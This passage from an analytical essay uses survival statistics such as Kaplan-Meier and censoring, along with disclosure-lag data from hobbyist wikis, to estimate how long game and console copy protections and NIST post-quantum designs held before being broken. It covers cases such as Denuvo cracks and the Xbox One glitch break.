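The drawback of starting from a full list, or frame, is that some break dates will be missing. In an invented example, the frame contains 40 consoles, and the researcher finds a dated break for 22, an undated break for 6, evidence of failed attempts for 5 and no evidence either way for 7. Hackers have then broken at least 28 of the 40, or 70 percent, and at most 35, or 88 percent. A list from memory might contain only the 22 dated breaks and the two best-known unbroken consoles, which gives a more precise figure, 92 percent, but one that is above the maximum of 88 percent.

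For the seven consoles with no information, the lack of a report may mean only that nobody wrote about a break. Recording them as unknown rather than unbroken widens the range and shows where more searching would help.

### Volckmann's 86 games

A list of restrictions is easier to build for PC games than for consoles, because online shops show which games went on sale and when. Many big releases use Denuvo, a copy-protection program introduced in 2014. It gives each copy of a game an authentication ticket that depends partly on the computer's hardware. Defeating Denuvo in a game is called cracking the game.

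According to heise's *Games*, economist William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo games that came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. These criteria don't favour famous cracks, because a game's protection, shop and release date don't depend on whether anyone later cracks it. The sample leaves out games sold only through other shops.

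Volckmann estimated the damage from a crack by comparing cracked games with similar ones that were still protected, so a list of well-known cracks would not have been enough. Crackers broke the protection on some games in the sample within a week of release, while on others it held for at least 12 weeks. An uncracked game gives only a minimum time to break, and that minimum stops growing if the publisher removes Denuvo.

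Volckmann used Steam reviews and player counts as stand-ins for sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. WN Hub reports Volckmann's estimate that a game lost about 20 percent of its revenue if it was cracked in the release week, 5 percent if cracked after six weeks, and almost nothing after 12.

He also looked for features that would predict a fast crack and found none. Heise reported that crackers did not defeat expensive or well-reviewed games sooner than others. If they had cracked the best sellers first, he could not have separated the effect of a crack from the effect of being a best seller.

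In this sample of 86 games, quality and price made no visible difference to how quickly a game was cracked, so the finding doesn't support the idea that popular products are broken faster. But the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. It also includes only commercial releases that their publishers thought worth protecting, so it does not show that crackers would give the same attention to a game nobody wanted.

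### Denuvo after the study

Denuvo's record has varied a good deal. In October 2017, Schneier (2017) reported one of its bad periods in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*. But in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, McNally (2026) recalled a long stretch when Denuvo was the only way to keep a big new game off piracy sites at launch.

That changed again in 2025 and 2026, largely through one anonymous cracker called voices38. 3DM's *破解界的G.O.A.T！Fitgirl统计voices38大神过去一年巨献作品* (2026) relayed a tally by FitGirl, who repackages pirated games. Between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026, voices38 issued 39 releases, or 33 not counting fixes to earlier cracks. The first was for an old version of Denuvo in *Total War: Three Kingdoms*. voices38 spent much of the winter studying the newest version and later cracked some games in their first week, including *LEGO Batman: Legacy of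 the Dark Knight* on its release day.

In the tally, voices38 cracked 33 games, with an average gap of nine to ten days between cracks. The headline of PlayGround.ru's *Статистика* misreports this gap as the average time taken to crack a game. The gap measures how often voices38 finished a game, and it would have been the same if all 33 games had been three years old when they were cracked.

Some of the games were old. On 5 and 6 September 2026, crackers released cracks for six games in about a day, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). Sobiraj's *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* (2026) reports that five of the six were by voices38 and came after a 21-day pause. One of the six games was *Mortal Kombat 1*, which dates from 2023 and so had been out for at least 32 months. *Pragmata*, by contrast, had taken voices38 a month.

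Even the number of games that voices38 has cracked is uncertain. The last row of the table below covers a bypass by a group called DenuvOwO, not a crack. The bypass tricks the protection without removing it from the game, and Windows users have to switch off some security features to use it.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | to 4 August | voices38's releases, including repairs |
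| 33 | to 4 August | the same, without repairs |
| 26 | September | games named in Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38 |
| about two dozen | October | games credited to voices38 in an index on Reddit |
| 173 | July | games that DenuvOwO said its Linux version supported |

The 26 comes from VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). The Entertainment Software Association, a trade group, cited the Reddit figure in a submission that Van der Sar covered in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker ‘voices38’*. Both are lower than FitGirl's earlier figure of 33, even though voices38 had released more cracks in the meantime.

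The figure of 173 games comes from 3DM's *Linux运行破解D加密取得重大突破！DenuvOwO宣布支持173款游戏* (2026), which noted that nobody outside the team had verified it. Under the coding rule, it would not count until someone outside the team did. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* explained that pirate groups label bypasses separately from cracks. Counting bypasses as breaks could raise the number of broken games several times over.

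These counts leave out the Denuvo games that remained uncracked, so they aren't break rates. To measure crack times for 2026, a researcher would list every Denuvo game released in, say, the first half of the year and follow each one for the same number of weeks. Starting from voices38's releases instead would mix three-year-old games with new ones and leave out the uncracked games.

Legal pressure also changed how much effort went into attacks. In September Denuvo sued voices38 and asked a court to help identify the cracker. DenuvOwO then announced it was shutting down, Sobiraj (2026) reported on 28 September in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. But voices38 still released cracks for *Atomfall* and another game in October, according to Van der Sar. A lull in cracks after a lawsuit would not mean the protection had become stronger.

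Denuvo is software, so its crack times do not apply to hardware. A publisher can put a newer version of Denuvo in its next game, but a console maker cannot change the boot ROM in machines it has sold. Breaking a console can open everything that runs on it, while a Denuvo crack opens one game. Denuvo crackers need only a computer and a copy of the game, and they do not risk destroying an expensive chip by mistake.

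Denuvo is more useful as a warning about sample size. Before a second cracker, 0xZeOn, returned in September 2026, Tom's Hardware described voices38 as the only known cracker working on current versions. The 33 cracks are therefore closer to one person's work on a few versions of one program than to 33 independent tests. The hardware cases also involve some of the same people, though on a smaller scale. Hotz worked on both the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and bushing worked on both the Wii and the PlayStation 3.

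### A list fixed in advance: post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have a better list than either gamers or console hackers. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 complete submissions to its competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anyone could study the designs and try to break them. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how many had failed by 1 November 2023.

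He used NIST's list because making his own would have left more "wiggle room" to choose cases that gave an interesting result. He defined a break as a public demonstration that the smallest proposed version of a design was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. He counted a design as unbroken if the evidence was unclear, so the true number of breakable designs could be much higher.

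| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, kept by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Cryptographers broke 21 of the 69 designs, or 30 percent, in the first round, which lasted a little over a year. This is close to an earlier estimate that Bernstein cites, of about a third broken within 12 months, based on the 15 entries in the competition that produced AES. The rate then fell to about 6 percent a year, as cryptographers broke a quarter of the remaining 48 over almost five more years. If the first-round rate had continued, they would have broken more than 80 percent of the 69 by November 2023. Cryptographers probably broke the weakest designs first, and they may also have lost interest in designs that NIST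 had dropped.

A design could reach a late round and still be broken completely. SIKE reached the fourth round a few weeks before two teams independently published fast attacks on it, one of which took about ten minutes on a single processor core. People recalling the competition would probably mention SIKE, but fewer would mention Odd Manhattan or Titanium, which NIST dropped even though nobody had broken them. NIST dropped 18 unbroken designs in all, more than a quarter of the list.

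The designs NIST kept did worse than the ones it dropped. Bernstein calculated that a random choice of 28 from the 48 would have had less than a 1 in 100 chance of doing so badly. The calculation treats each failure as independent, which he acknowledged is not the case. One paper broke four of the ten broken designs and another broke two, so the ten failures came from six lines of attack. Bernstein suggested that NIST might have favoured speed over security, or that its choice had drawn more attackers to the designs it kept. The second explanation would also apply to popular consoles.

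The share of designs broken also depends on what counts as a break. For 13 of the 33 broken designs, researchers had only estimated the cost of an attack, and some of those attacks would be far too expensive to carry out. Counting only the other 20, whose attacks were demonstrated or almost free, lowers the share from 48 to 29 percent.

A fixed list makes disagreements easy to find. NIST's list of designs broken in the first round differed from Bernstein's on three named entries. He also compared his data with another published list and explained every difference. But he already knew the competition had a high failure rate when he chose it. An analyst who chooses a list for its striking result is still selecting by fame, even if the list is complete.

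The 48 percent is not an estimate for hardware. NIST published the full designs and invited attacks, while console makers keep their designs secret. Academics gain credit by publishing a break, while console attackers may prefer to keep one private. Bernstein also counted only flaws in the designs, not errors in the software or hardware that runs them. By that rule, the PlayStation 3's signature method would count as unbroken, because the mistake was in how Sony used it.

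## Include the restrictions that had not been broken

A list made in advance usually includes devices that nobody has broken yet. Dropping them makes the estimated time to break too short, because the devices still unbroken when observation ends tend to be the ones that last longest. Recording them as "never broken" makes the estimate too long, because hackers will break some of them later. Steil's 2007 table has only one "not yet", so a reader can check both errors by hand.

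### Two ways to mishandle the PlayStation 3

Nine rows of the table give a time to break: 0.5 months for the AppleTV, 1 each for the Wii and the iPhone, 2 for the PSP, 3 for the dbox2, 4 for the Xbox, 6 for the DS, and 12 each for the GameCube and the Xbox 360. The mean is 4.6 months. It does not include the PlayStation 3, which had gone 13 months without being broken by the date of the lecture, longer than any of the nine.

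Hackers broke the console's restriction within about three years of the lecture. Entering it as "never broken" would make the mean infinite and imply that one restriction in ten lasts forever.

Dividing the total time observed by the number of breaks gives a better figure. The ten devices together spent 41.5 + 13 = 54.5 device-months on sale and unbroken, where a device-month is one model observed for one month. Nine breaks in 54.5 device-months is one every 6.1 months. But this calculation assumes that all devices share one constant break rate. At that rate, a device would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of lasting 48 months, yet by Steil's count the PlayStation 3 went on to do so.

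Leaving out unbroken devices can also make newer devices look weaker than they are. In a list of broken devices compiled at the end of 2007, every device released that year has a time to break of 12 months or less, however strong its lock was. Steil remarked in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that recent devices tended to be broken more quickly, but leaving out unbroken devices could produce that pattern even if locks had not become weaker.

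### The Kaplan-Meier estimate by hand

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. The analyst goes through the break times in order. At each one, the analyst takes the devices that were unbroken and under observation just before it, and works out what fraction of them survived. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated share of devices still unbroken after *t* months:

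*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)*

Here *n* is the number of devices still at risk just before a break time, *d* is the number that hackers broke at that time, and the product covers every break time up to *t*. A censored device counts towards *n* until its observation ends, and never counts towards *d*.

| Months since release | At risk (*n*) | Broken (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | Share still unbroken |
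|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.78 | 70% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 10% |

The median time to break is the earliest time by which at least half the devices have been broken, which is 3 months here. The PlayStation 3 counts towards *n* in every row, so the share still unbroken stops at 10 percent instead of falling to zero. The table has no row for 13 months because nothing broke then, and the estimate cannot extend beyond 13 months.

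The median of the nine known times is also 3 months, so dropping the PlayStation 3 would not have changed it. But without the PlayStation 3, the table would suggest that no restriction lasts more than a year.

The estimate is also rough because it comes from only ten devices. A standard calculation from the ranked times puts the true median between 1 and 12 months, with about 98 percent confidence. That range assumes the ten are a random sample of restrictions, but Steil did not choose them at random.

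The formula is more useful when observation of a device ends early. Suppose the slide had listed an eleventh device that had been on sale for only 3.5 months and was still unbroken. The formula would count it as at risk at the first four break times and exclude it after that, which would give an estimated 11 percent of devices unbroken after 12 months. Ignoring the eleventh device would give 10 percent, and treating it as never broken would give 18 percent.

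### The iPod and the PlayStation 2

Two rows of the 2007 table have no exact time. The iPod's "<12 months" means that hackers broke it within its first year. The PlayStation 2's "?" could mean any time up to about nine years. Statisticians call such times interval-censored, because the break fell somewhere between two known dates. Filling in a midpoint, such as six months for the iPod, would invent a precise time.

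The missing dates for the iPod and the PlayStation 2 make little difference to the median. The safest approach is to calculate it twice, using the earliest and the latest possible times. If hackers broke both devices almost immediately, the median for all twelve is 2 months. If the iPod lasted 12 months and the PlayStation 2 nearly nine years, it is 4 months.

The two breaks matter much more to the average from device-months. They raise the number of events to eleven, and the time observed is between 54.5 and about 174 device-months. The average time to break is then somewhere between 5 and 16 months, and most of that range comes from the uncertain date of the first PlayStation 2 break. Searching old magazines and forums for that date would narrow the range far more than any statistical method.

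### What two late breaks do to the average

Since hackers have now broken the PlayStation 3, an analyst can replace its 13-month minimum with 48 months, from the "4 years" in Steil's 2010 table. The analyst might also be tempted to add the Xbox One, at about 148 months.

| Devices included | Mean, months | Median, months |
|---|---|---|
| Nine with known times in 2007 | 4.6 | 3 |
| The same, with the PlayStation 3 at 48 | 9.0 | 3 |
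| The same, with the Xbox One at 148 | 21.6 | 4 |

The mean more than quadruples, to about 22 months, while the median rises by one month. The Xbox One accounts for more than 60% of the total time. In a sample this small, the mean depends mostly on whether the compiler included one exceptional device.

Updating the PlayStation 3 entry is sounder than adding the Xbox One. The PlayStation 3 was already on the slide, so updating it only means observing the same device for longer. The Xbox One was not on the slide, and the reason for adding it is that its late break made news. That is selection by fame, just like leaving out an obscure device that has not been broken. It can look like a genuine correction because it moves the average in the same direction.

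An analyst who wants to add newer devices needs a rule that also brings in less famous ones. One possible rule adds every PlayStation and Xbox generation since 2007 (the PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5, Xbox One and Xbox Series consoles). This raises the median to 6 months, whatever their exact dates, because hackers did not fully open any of them in its first year. Listing two later versions of the Xbox One separately raises the median to 12 months. A rule that covered tablets would instead add the iPad, which took one day to break.

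### The Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Its engineers designed it assuming that attackers would have physical access to it. Tony Chen, one of the engineers responsible for the console's security, explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the console does not trust any data it reads from flash storage, the hard drive or even its working memory.

Microsoft also tried to limit what an attacker could gain from any one flaw. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected and signed the applications, kernel, hypervisor and firmware separately, and tied them to keys that changed over time, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. The boot ROM of the console's security processor was the only critical code not covered by this system.

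Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*. By 2019, the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had each lasted close to six years without a crack that allowed piracy or cheating. Chen described this that year as a first for games consoles.

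Other sources contradict parts of that claim. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports that the PlayStation 4 had been jailbroken, or freed of its software restrictions, by 2016. ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History*, a chronology kept by hobbyists, lists a 2017 Xbox One exploit that let owners edit their saved games, a mild form of cheating. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before its finder published it.

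The wiki lists many partial successes of this kind. Someone copied the contents of an Xbox One game six days before the console went on sale, but copying a game is much easier than getting a console to run the copy. Several later exploits gave hackers administrator rights in Developer Mode, which lets owners run their own applications. The table below shows the events that come closest to a break.

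| Date | Event | Months from release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | A published exploit allows edited saved games | 42 |
| 15 July 2024 | Hackers release an exploit that controls the part of the system where applications run | 128 |
| July 2024 | Hackers release a tool for copying games off the console | 128 |
| March 2026 | Gaasedelen demonstrates control from the boot ROM upwards | 148 |

Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt developed the July 2024 exploit, named Collateral Damage. It gave owners control of a virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment within the console. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, one of the two developers said this was not a jailbreak because Developer Mode already gives owners access to the same environment. In August, the hobbyist group Xbox One Research reported in *A few things have happened since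 the last news recap* (2024) that Microsoft had patched the flaw and removed from its store the application the exploit relied on. The group had also found two ways to copy games off the console, the second after an update stopped the first.

The choice of date again depends on the forbidden use. The Xbox One lasted 128 months if that use is "unapproved code outside Developer Mode", and 148 months if it is "unapproved code at every level of the system". Adding the Xbox One to Steil's devices gives a median of 4 months either way.

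Markus Gaasedelen presented the full break at the RE//verse conference, and Schneier drew attention to it on 23 March in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The break required two voltage glitches in the same start-up. A voltage glitch cuts the power to a chip for an instant so that the chip skips or garbles an instruction. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each glitch worked about once in 100 attempts, so both worked together about once in 10,000, and finding the right settings took up to millions of restarts. The break gave Gaasedelen control of every layer of the console through a flaw that Microsoft cannot correct with an update.

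Gaasedelen had probably succeeded before the March 2026 demonstration. ConsoleMods Wiki records that he ran code in the boot ROM on 12 May, under the alias Doom. The entry gives no year, but its position in the chronology puts it between 2022 and 2025, at least ten months before the demonstration. Under the coding rule, an announcement alone does not count as a break, so the date of the break remains March 2026 and the earlier date is in the notes column.

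According to Kotaku, the break works on the original 2013 model but not on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X. Microsoft's slides in *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) list "glitch protection for physical hardware attacks" among the One X's features. Because the One X has its own defence against this kind of attack, it needs a separate row under the coding rule. Few owners of the original model will use the method, because it involves soldering and Pure Xbox judged it very difficult to carry out.

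It is harder to say how much of the 148 months was due to strong protection. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One two to one, as Kotaku notes, so fewer people owned an Xbox One and had a reason to attack it. Since 2016, owners have also been able to use Developer Mode, which is available on any retail Xbox according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. Many used it to run emulators, programs that imitate older consoles. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* reports that parts of the Xbox community therefore saw no need to hack the console.

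Steil argued that the PlayStation 3 would have stayed unhacked if Sony had kept Other OS. The Xbox One is a fair test of that argument because Microsoft kept Developer Mode. Gaasedelen broke the console anyway, attracted by what he called a "task that many wrote off as impossible". Giving hobbyists a permitted outlet may delay a break, but it does not remove every motive, and a reputation for being unhackable gives people another reason to try.

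Developer Mode cannot run retail games, so it was no use to people who wanted those games for free. Pirates therefore had as much reason to attack the Xbox One as any other console that sold as well. Their failure over 12 years is better evidence of strong protection than the absence of homebrew.

### When a device leaves the sample for a reason

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that a censored device would later have faced the same break rate as the devices still under observation. That is reasonable for the PlayStation 3 in 2007, because Steil stopped observing it when he gave his lecture, and the date of the congress had nothing to do with the console's strength. But devices often drop out for reasons linked to how likely they were to be broken. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and it can make the estimate too high or too low.

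One common reason is that the product loses its value. Microsoft stopped making all Xbox One consoles by the end of 2020 to concentrate on the Xbox Series consoles, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft says all Xbox One consoles were discontinued in 2020*. An analyst who stopped observing then would have recorded the console as unbroken at 85 months. The Kaplan-Meier estimate would treat it as if people had kept attacking it as hard as a console still on sale. If most attackers had moved on to newer machines, its later years would be weak evidence of how a current product would fare.

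Makers also withdraw restrictions. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that the Xbox One would have to connect to the internet every 24 hours and that owners could not use a game disc on more than one console. It dropped both restrictions after severe criticism, so hackers never attacked either one. Makers are probably most likely to withdraw the restrictions that annoy owners most, and hackers are probably keenest to break those same ones. If so, withdrawal removes from the sample restrictions that would have been broken early, which makes restrictions in general look more durable than they are.

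Sometimes the reason to break a restriction disappears. Ethereum switched to a system without mining in September 2022, four months after NiceHash unlocked 90 percent of full mining speed on the last two limited Nvidia models. If the coding rule had counted a limit as broken only at 100 percent of full speed, those two models would still have been unbroken at the time of the switch. That would not have shown that the last 10 percent was secure, because nobody had much reason to keep attacking it.

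The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the time to break can also be too short. If a maker withdraws its best-protected product because the protection makes it slow or expensive, the estimate treats a strong restriction as an average one.

No formula can detect informative censoring from break times alone, but an analyst can see how much it might change the result by recalculating under two extreme assumptions. The first is that hackers would have broken each retired device the day after it left observation, and the second is that they would never have broken it. For the invented eleventh device on Steil's slide, the share unbroken after 12 months would be 9 percent under the first assumption and 18 percent under the second, compared with the ordinary estimate of 11 percent. If half the devices in a sample had left early, the two results would be too far apart to support much of a conclusion.

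### Restrictions retired unbroken

The two later Xbox One models are the clearest examples of restrictions that lasted beyond the end of the product's production. The Xbox One S went on sale in August 2016 and the Xbox One X in November 2017, and Microsoft stopped making both in 2020. When Gaasedelen gave his talk, 115 months after the One S was released and 100 months after the One X, no one had demonstrated full control of either. The 2024 exploit worked on both models, but only in the part of the system where applications run.

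These restrictions could still be broken. Hackers broke the original Xbox One more than five years after Microsoft stopped making it, and they found new methods for the Xbox 360 when it was even older. In October 2026, when the Xbox 360 was almost 21 years old, a developer named Grimdoomer released a persistent modification that bypasses its hypervisor using software alone, according to *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026). People had been running copied games on the console since its first months and unsigned code since its second year, so this break was late only if we count just the methods that need no change to the hardware.

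People keep trying to break devices that are no longer sold because some reasons for doing so remain. TechSpot noted that the Xbox One break would help archivists who want to preserve the console's software once its online services close. Attackers can also use equipment and techniques that did not exist when the device was designed. An analyst should therefore keep checking retired devices, and record the retirement date in its own column so that readers can see how long each device was a current product.

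A restriction can also disappear too soon to provide much evidence. In 1998 the American retailer Circuit City launched DIVX, a rental disc that stopped playing 48 hours after its first use unless the customer paid again. The company abandoned it in 1999. Even if nobody broke DIVX in that time, it would add only about one device-year without a break, and the GameCube and the Xbox 360 both lasted that long before hackers broke them. Until someone has searched for a break, the DIVX row should read "unknown".

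### How little one survivor proves

People who defend a restriction often point to a device that nobody has broken. The value of this evidence depends on how long people have been observing the device. Suppose the break rate is a constant *r* per year. The chance of seeing no break in *T* device-years is then

*e^(−rT)*

where *e* is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *r*. The answer is almost exactly 3/*T*. If the true rate were any higher, there would be more than a 95 percent chance of at least one break in that time.

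Chen's 2019 claim, for example, covered two consoles that had each lasted close to six years, or about 12 device-years without a break, leaving aside Kotaku's earlier date for the PlayStation 4. The upper limit on the rate is 3/12 = 0.25 breaks per device-year. So even if Chen was right about both consoles, his evidence was compatible with locks that last only four years on average. It was also compatible with locks that last for ever, because a record with no breaks sets no lower limit on the rate.

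The PlayStation 3's record showed even less in 2007. The console had gone thirteen months without a break, which is compatible with an average time to break of 4.3 months, slightly below the 4.6-month mean of the nine devices that hackers had already broken. Its survival was not yet good evidence that it was stronger than the rest, so anyone who called it stronger was relying on its design.

A single break doesn't narrow the estimate of a lock's average life much. The Xbox One was broken after 12.3 years. If the rate of breaks is constant, the 95 percent range for that average runs from a little over three years to more than 400. Pooling devices helps only if they break independently. By March 2026, the Xbox One S and One X had together gone about 18 device-years without a break, which gives an upper limit of 0.17 breaks a year. But they share much of their design and many attackers, so a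 method that worked on one might well work on the other.

The 3/*T* limit also fails if someone chooses the device because it survived. If 20 devices each have a 5 percent chance of lasting 12 years, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If a defender presents that survivor as typical, the calculation gives a limit of 0.25 breaks a year, although the true rate for all 20 is about that high and most of them were broken years earlier. To use the limit properly, an analyst has to choose the device before knowing whether it survived, or include all 20. Someone may also have broken an apparent survivor without disclosing it, so its years without a break may be fewer than they seem.

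A constant break rate is a doubtful assumption for consoles in late 2026. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that in September hackers released the first PlayStation 5 jailbreak that practically any owner could use, almost six years after the console's release. Barr argues that AI coding tools now let people with no programming skill attack their own devices. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that in October hackers jailbroke the Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, less than 17 months after the console went on sale. If such tools raise the break rate, they raise it for every device still unbroken, including the Xbox One S and One X. The years those consoles survived against people working without AI would then overstate how long they are likely to last.

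## Measure how long breaks stay private

Every time to break given so far ends with a public event, but somebody usually had the break working before the public heard about it. The measured time therefore has two parts:

*time to public break = time to private break + disclosure lag*

The disclosure lag is the time between a private break and the public break that reveals it. Subtracting the lag from the time until the public break shows how long a lock held against its most capable attackers. Few hackers publish the date they first succeeded, but wikis kept by hobbyists who study Nintendo's consoles often list the dates of both breaks.

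### Nine hardware flaws in the Nintendo Switch

Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* gives, for most entries, when the flaw was discovered, when it was publicly disclosed and who found it. Nine of the flaws are in the console's hardware. Several of their discovery dates are vague, such as "Summer 2017" or "Late 2018", so the table below gives the shortest and longest lag between discovery and disclosure that each entry allows. Summer here means June to August, "early" means January to March and "late" means October to December.

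| Flaw | Discovered | Disclosed | Possible lag, months | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption engine's saved state poorly checked | December 2017 | 20 January 2018 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.2 |
| Boot ROM flaw in USB recovery mode | January 2018 | 23 April 2018 | 2.7–3.7 | 3.2 |
| Graphics processor can bypass memory protection | summer 2017 | 28 December 2017 | 3.9–6.9 | 5.4 |
| Keys can be overwritten a piece at a time | summer 2017, as a theory | 9 April 2018 | 7.3–10.3 | 8.8 |
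| Altered start-up settings survive some resets | May 2020 | 30 April 2021 | 11–12 | 11.5 |
| Boot ROM trusts saved memory settings | 2017 | 16 December 2018 | 11.5–23.5 | 17.5 |
| Security coprocessor leaves signature data behind | late 2018 or early 2019 | August 2020 | 16–23 | 19.5 |
| Security coprocessor accepts forged signatures | late 2018 or early 2019 | August 2020 | 16–23 | 19.5 |
| Attackers can take over the coprocessor's own boot ROM | late 2018 | January 2021 | 24–28 | 26 |

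The median of the nine middle values is 11.5 months. The vague dates could shift it by at most half a month, to 11 months if every discovery came as late as the wording allows, or to 12 if every discovery came as early as possible.

The lag in the fourth row starts in the summer of 2017, when hackers suspected the flaw. They confirmed it only on 9 April 2018, the day they disclosed it. Counting from the confirmation would make the lag zero but leave the median at 11.5 months, because either lag is below the median.

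Nine cases are a small sample. The ranked-times calculation used for Steil's devices puts the true median lag between about 3 and 20 months, with 96 percent confidence. That range assumes the cases are independent, but they are not, and the median depends a good deal on the habits of a few people. Switchbrew lists one hacker, SciresM, among the finders of six of the flaws, and another, hexkyz, among the finders of five. The two coprocessor flaws with identical dates also look like one decision to publish.

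Most of these nine flaws are not breaks by themselves, because they are useful only to somebody who already has another way into the console. Switchbrew calls the one involving start-up settings "mostly useless" on its own. The USB recovery flaw did give full control of the console without any other flaw, and it had the second-shortest lag of the nine, about three months. If flaws that matter to ordinary owners come out sooner than obscure ones, a median over all flaws overstates how long a usable break stays private.

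### Why finders publish when they do

People who find a flaw often wait to publish it until the maker has fixed it. Switchbrew also lists flaws in TrustZone, the protected part of the Switch's main processor. Hackers knew of one in 2017 and of another by December of that year. Nintendo fixed both in system version 8.0.0, and both became public on 15 April 2019. The shared date suggests that the finders kept the flaws secret until the update made them useless on newer software. The second flaw stayed private for about 16 months, but most of that may be the time Nintendo took to find the problem.

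Hackers sometimes find a flaw by comparing the code before and after the update that fixes it. Switchbrew credits one minor flaw to "everyone who diff'd 2.3.0 and 3.0.0", who found it in early July 2017 and disclosed it on 30 July. Such lags are short, but they don't show how long a break can stay secret, because the maker knew of the flaw before the hackers did. Another TrustZone flaw existed only in the console's first software version, and hackers found it in December 2017, several updates later. An analyst should leave such cases out of an estimate of how long breaks stay private, or at least count them separately.

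The list also omits every flaw that someone has found but not disclosed. If a hacker discovered a hardware flaw in 2019 and still keeps it secret, its lag is already longer than any in the table, but the table doesn't include it. The median of about a year covers only flaws that have been disclosed.

### The 3DS and the DSi

3dbrew's *3DS System Flaws* covers Nintendo's previous handheld. Its tables of hardware and boot ROM flaws give only discovery dates, so they can't show how long those flaws stayed private. Its tables of flaws in the software that runs on the console's security processor also give some disclosure dates. For the first nine of these flaws with both dates, the median time from discovery to disclosure is between 5 and 9 months, depending on how one reads the vague entries.

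The lags for individual 3DS flaws vary far more than the Switch's. Two hackers found a flaw in the 3DS's factory software on 9 May 2017 and published it ten days later. According to the 3dbrew wiki, people knew of a weakness in the console's recovery software in "2012-2013?", but the wiki's account of it dates from 2 January 2017, three to five years later. The wiki credits the flaw to "everyone", which suggests it was common knowledge within a small circle before anyone wrote it down.

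Conference dates also affect how long breaks stay private. Two of the nine flaws came out in one talk at the Chaos Communication Congress on 27 December 2015, and a third followed within a month because the talk revealed enough for someone else to work it out. The congress is annual, so a hacker who finds a flaw at a random time of year and saves it for the next congress will wait six months on average, however strong the restriction is.

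3dbrew's hardware table contains evidence of rediscovery, though it has no disclosure dates. A hacker named derrek found a flaw in the 3DS's boot ROM at the end of February 2014, and WulfyStylez found it independently in May 2015, almost 15 months later. The page also describes equipment that Neimod built in the console's early days to copy its working memory. Neimod posted photographs of the equipment but later made them private, and never released the method. Other people eventually got the same data using homebrew.

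DSiBrew's *DSi system flaws* gives the dates of discovery and public disclosure for four hardware flaws in the Nintendo DSi, which went on sale in 2008. Hackers found most of them in 2022, about 14 years later.

| DSi flaw | Discovered | Disclosed | Possible lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage start-up code can load into protected memory | 2022 | 19 December 2022 | 0–12 |
| Signing keys in leaked Nintendo files | December 2023 or January 2024 | July 2024 | 5–8 |
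| Start-up check fails under a glitch | 2022 | November or December 2023 | 10–24 |
| Signature check ignores an error | 2022, or possibly 2024 | partly in November 2023, the rest on 1 February 2026 | 10–49 |

The last row has two disclosure dates because hackers published the flaw first and a further consequence of it over two years later. The lag is one or two years if the first disclosure counts, and about four if the second does. By 2022 nobody had money at stake in the DSi, but its hackers still took months or years to publish. People can therefore keep a break private without a commercial motive. Some finders are busy, some want a complete result before writing anything, and some wait for a conference.

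In all three wikis, hobbyists' breaks commonly stay private for a few months to two years. But these hobbyists publish most of what they find. Someone who breaks a lock to sell access has less reason to record the date on a wiki.

### The race to publish the Switch boot ROM flaw

A group that meant to sell access helped end the secrecy around the Switch's USB recovery flaw, which was in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia Tegra X1 chip. Switchbrew dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow, the team that had worked out the PlayStation 3's signing keys. It also names four other people or teams who found the flaw independently, including ReSwitched, and adds "many others".

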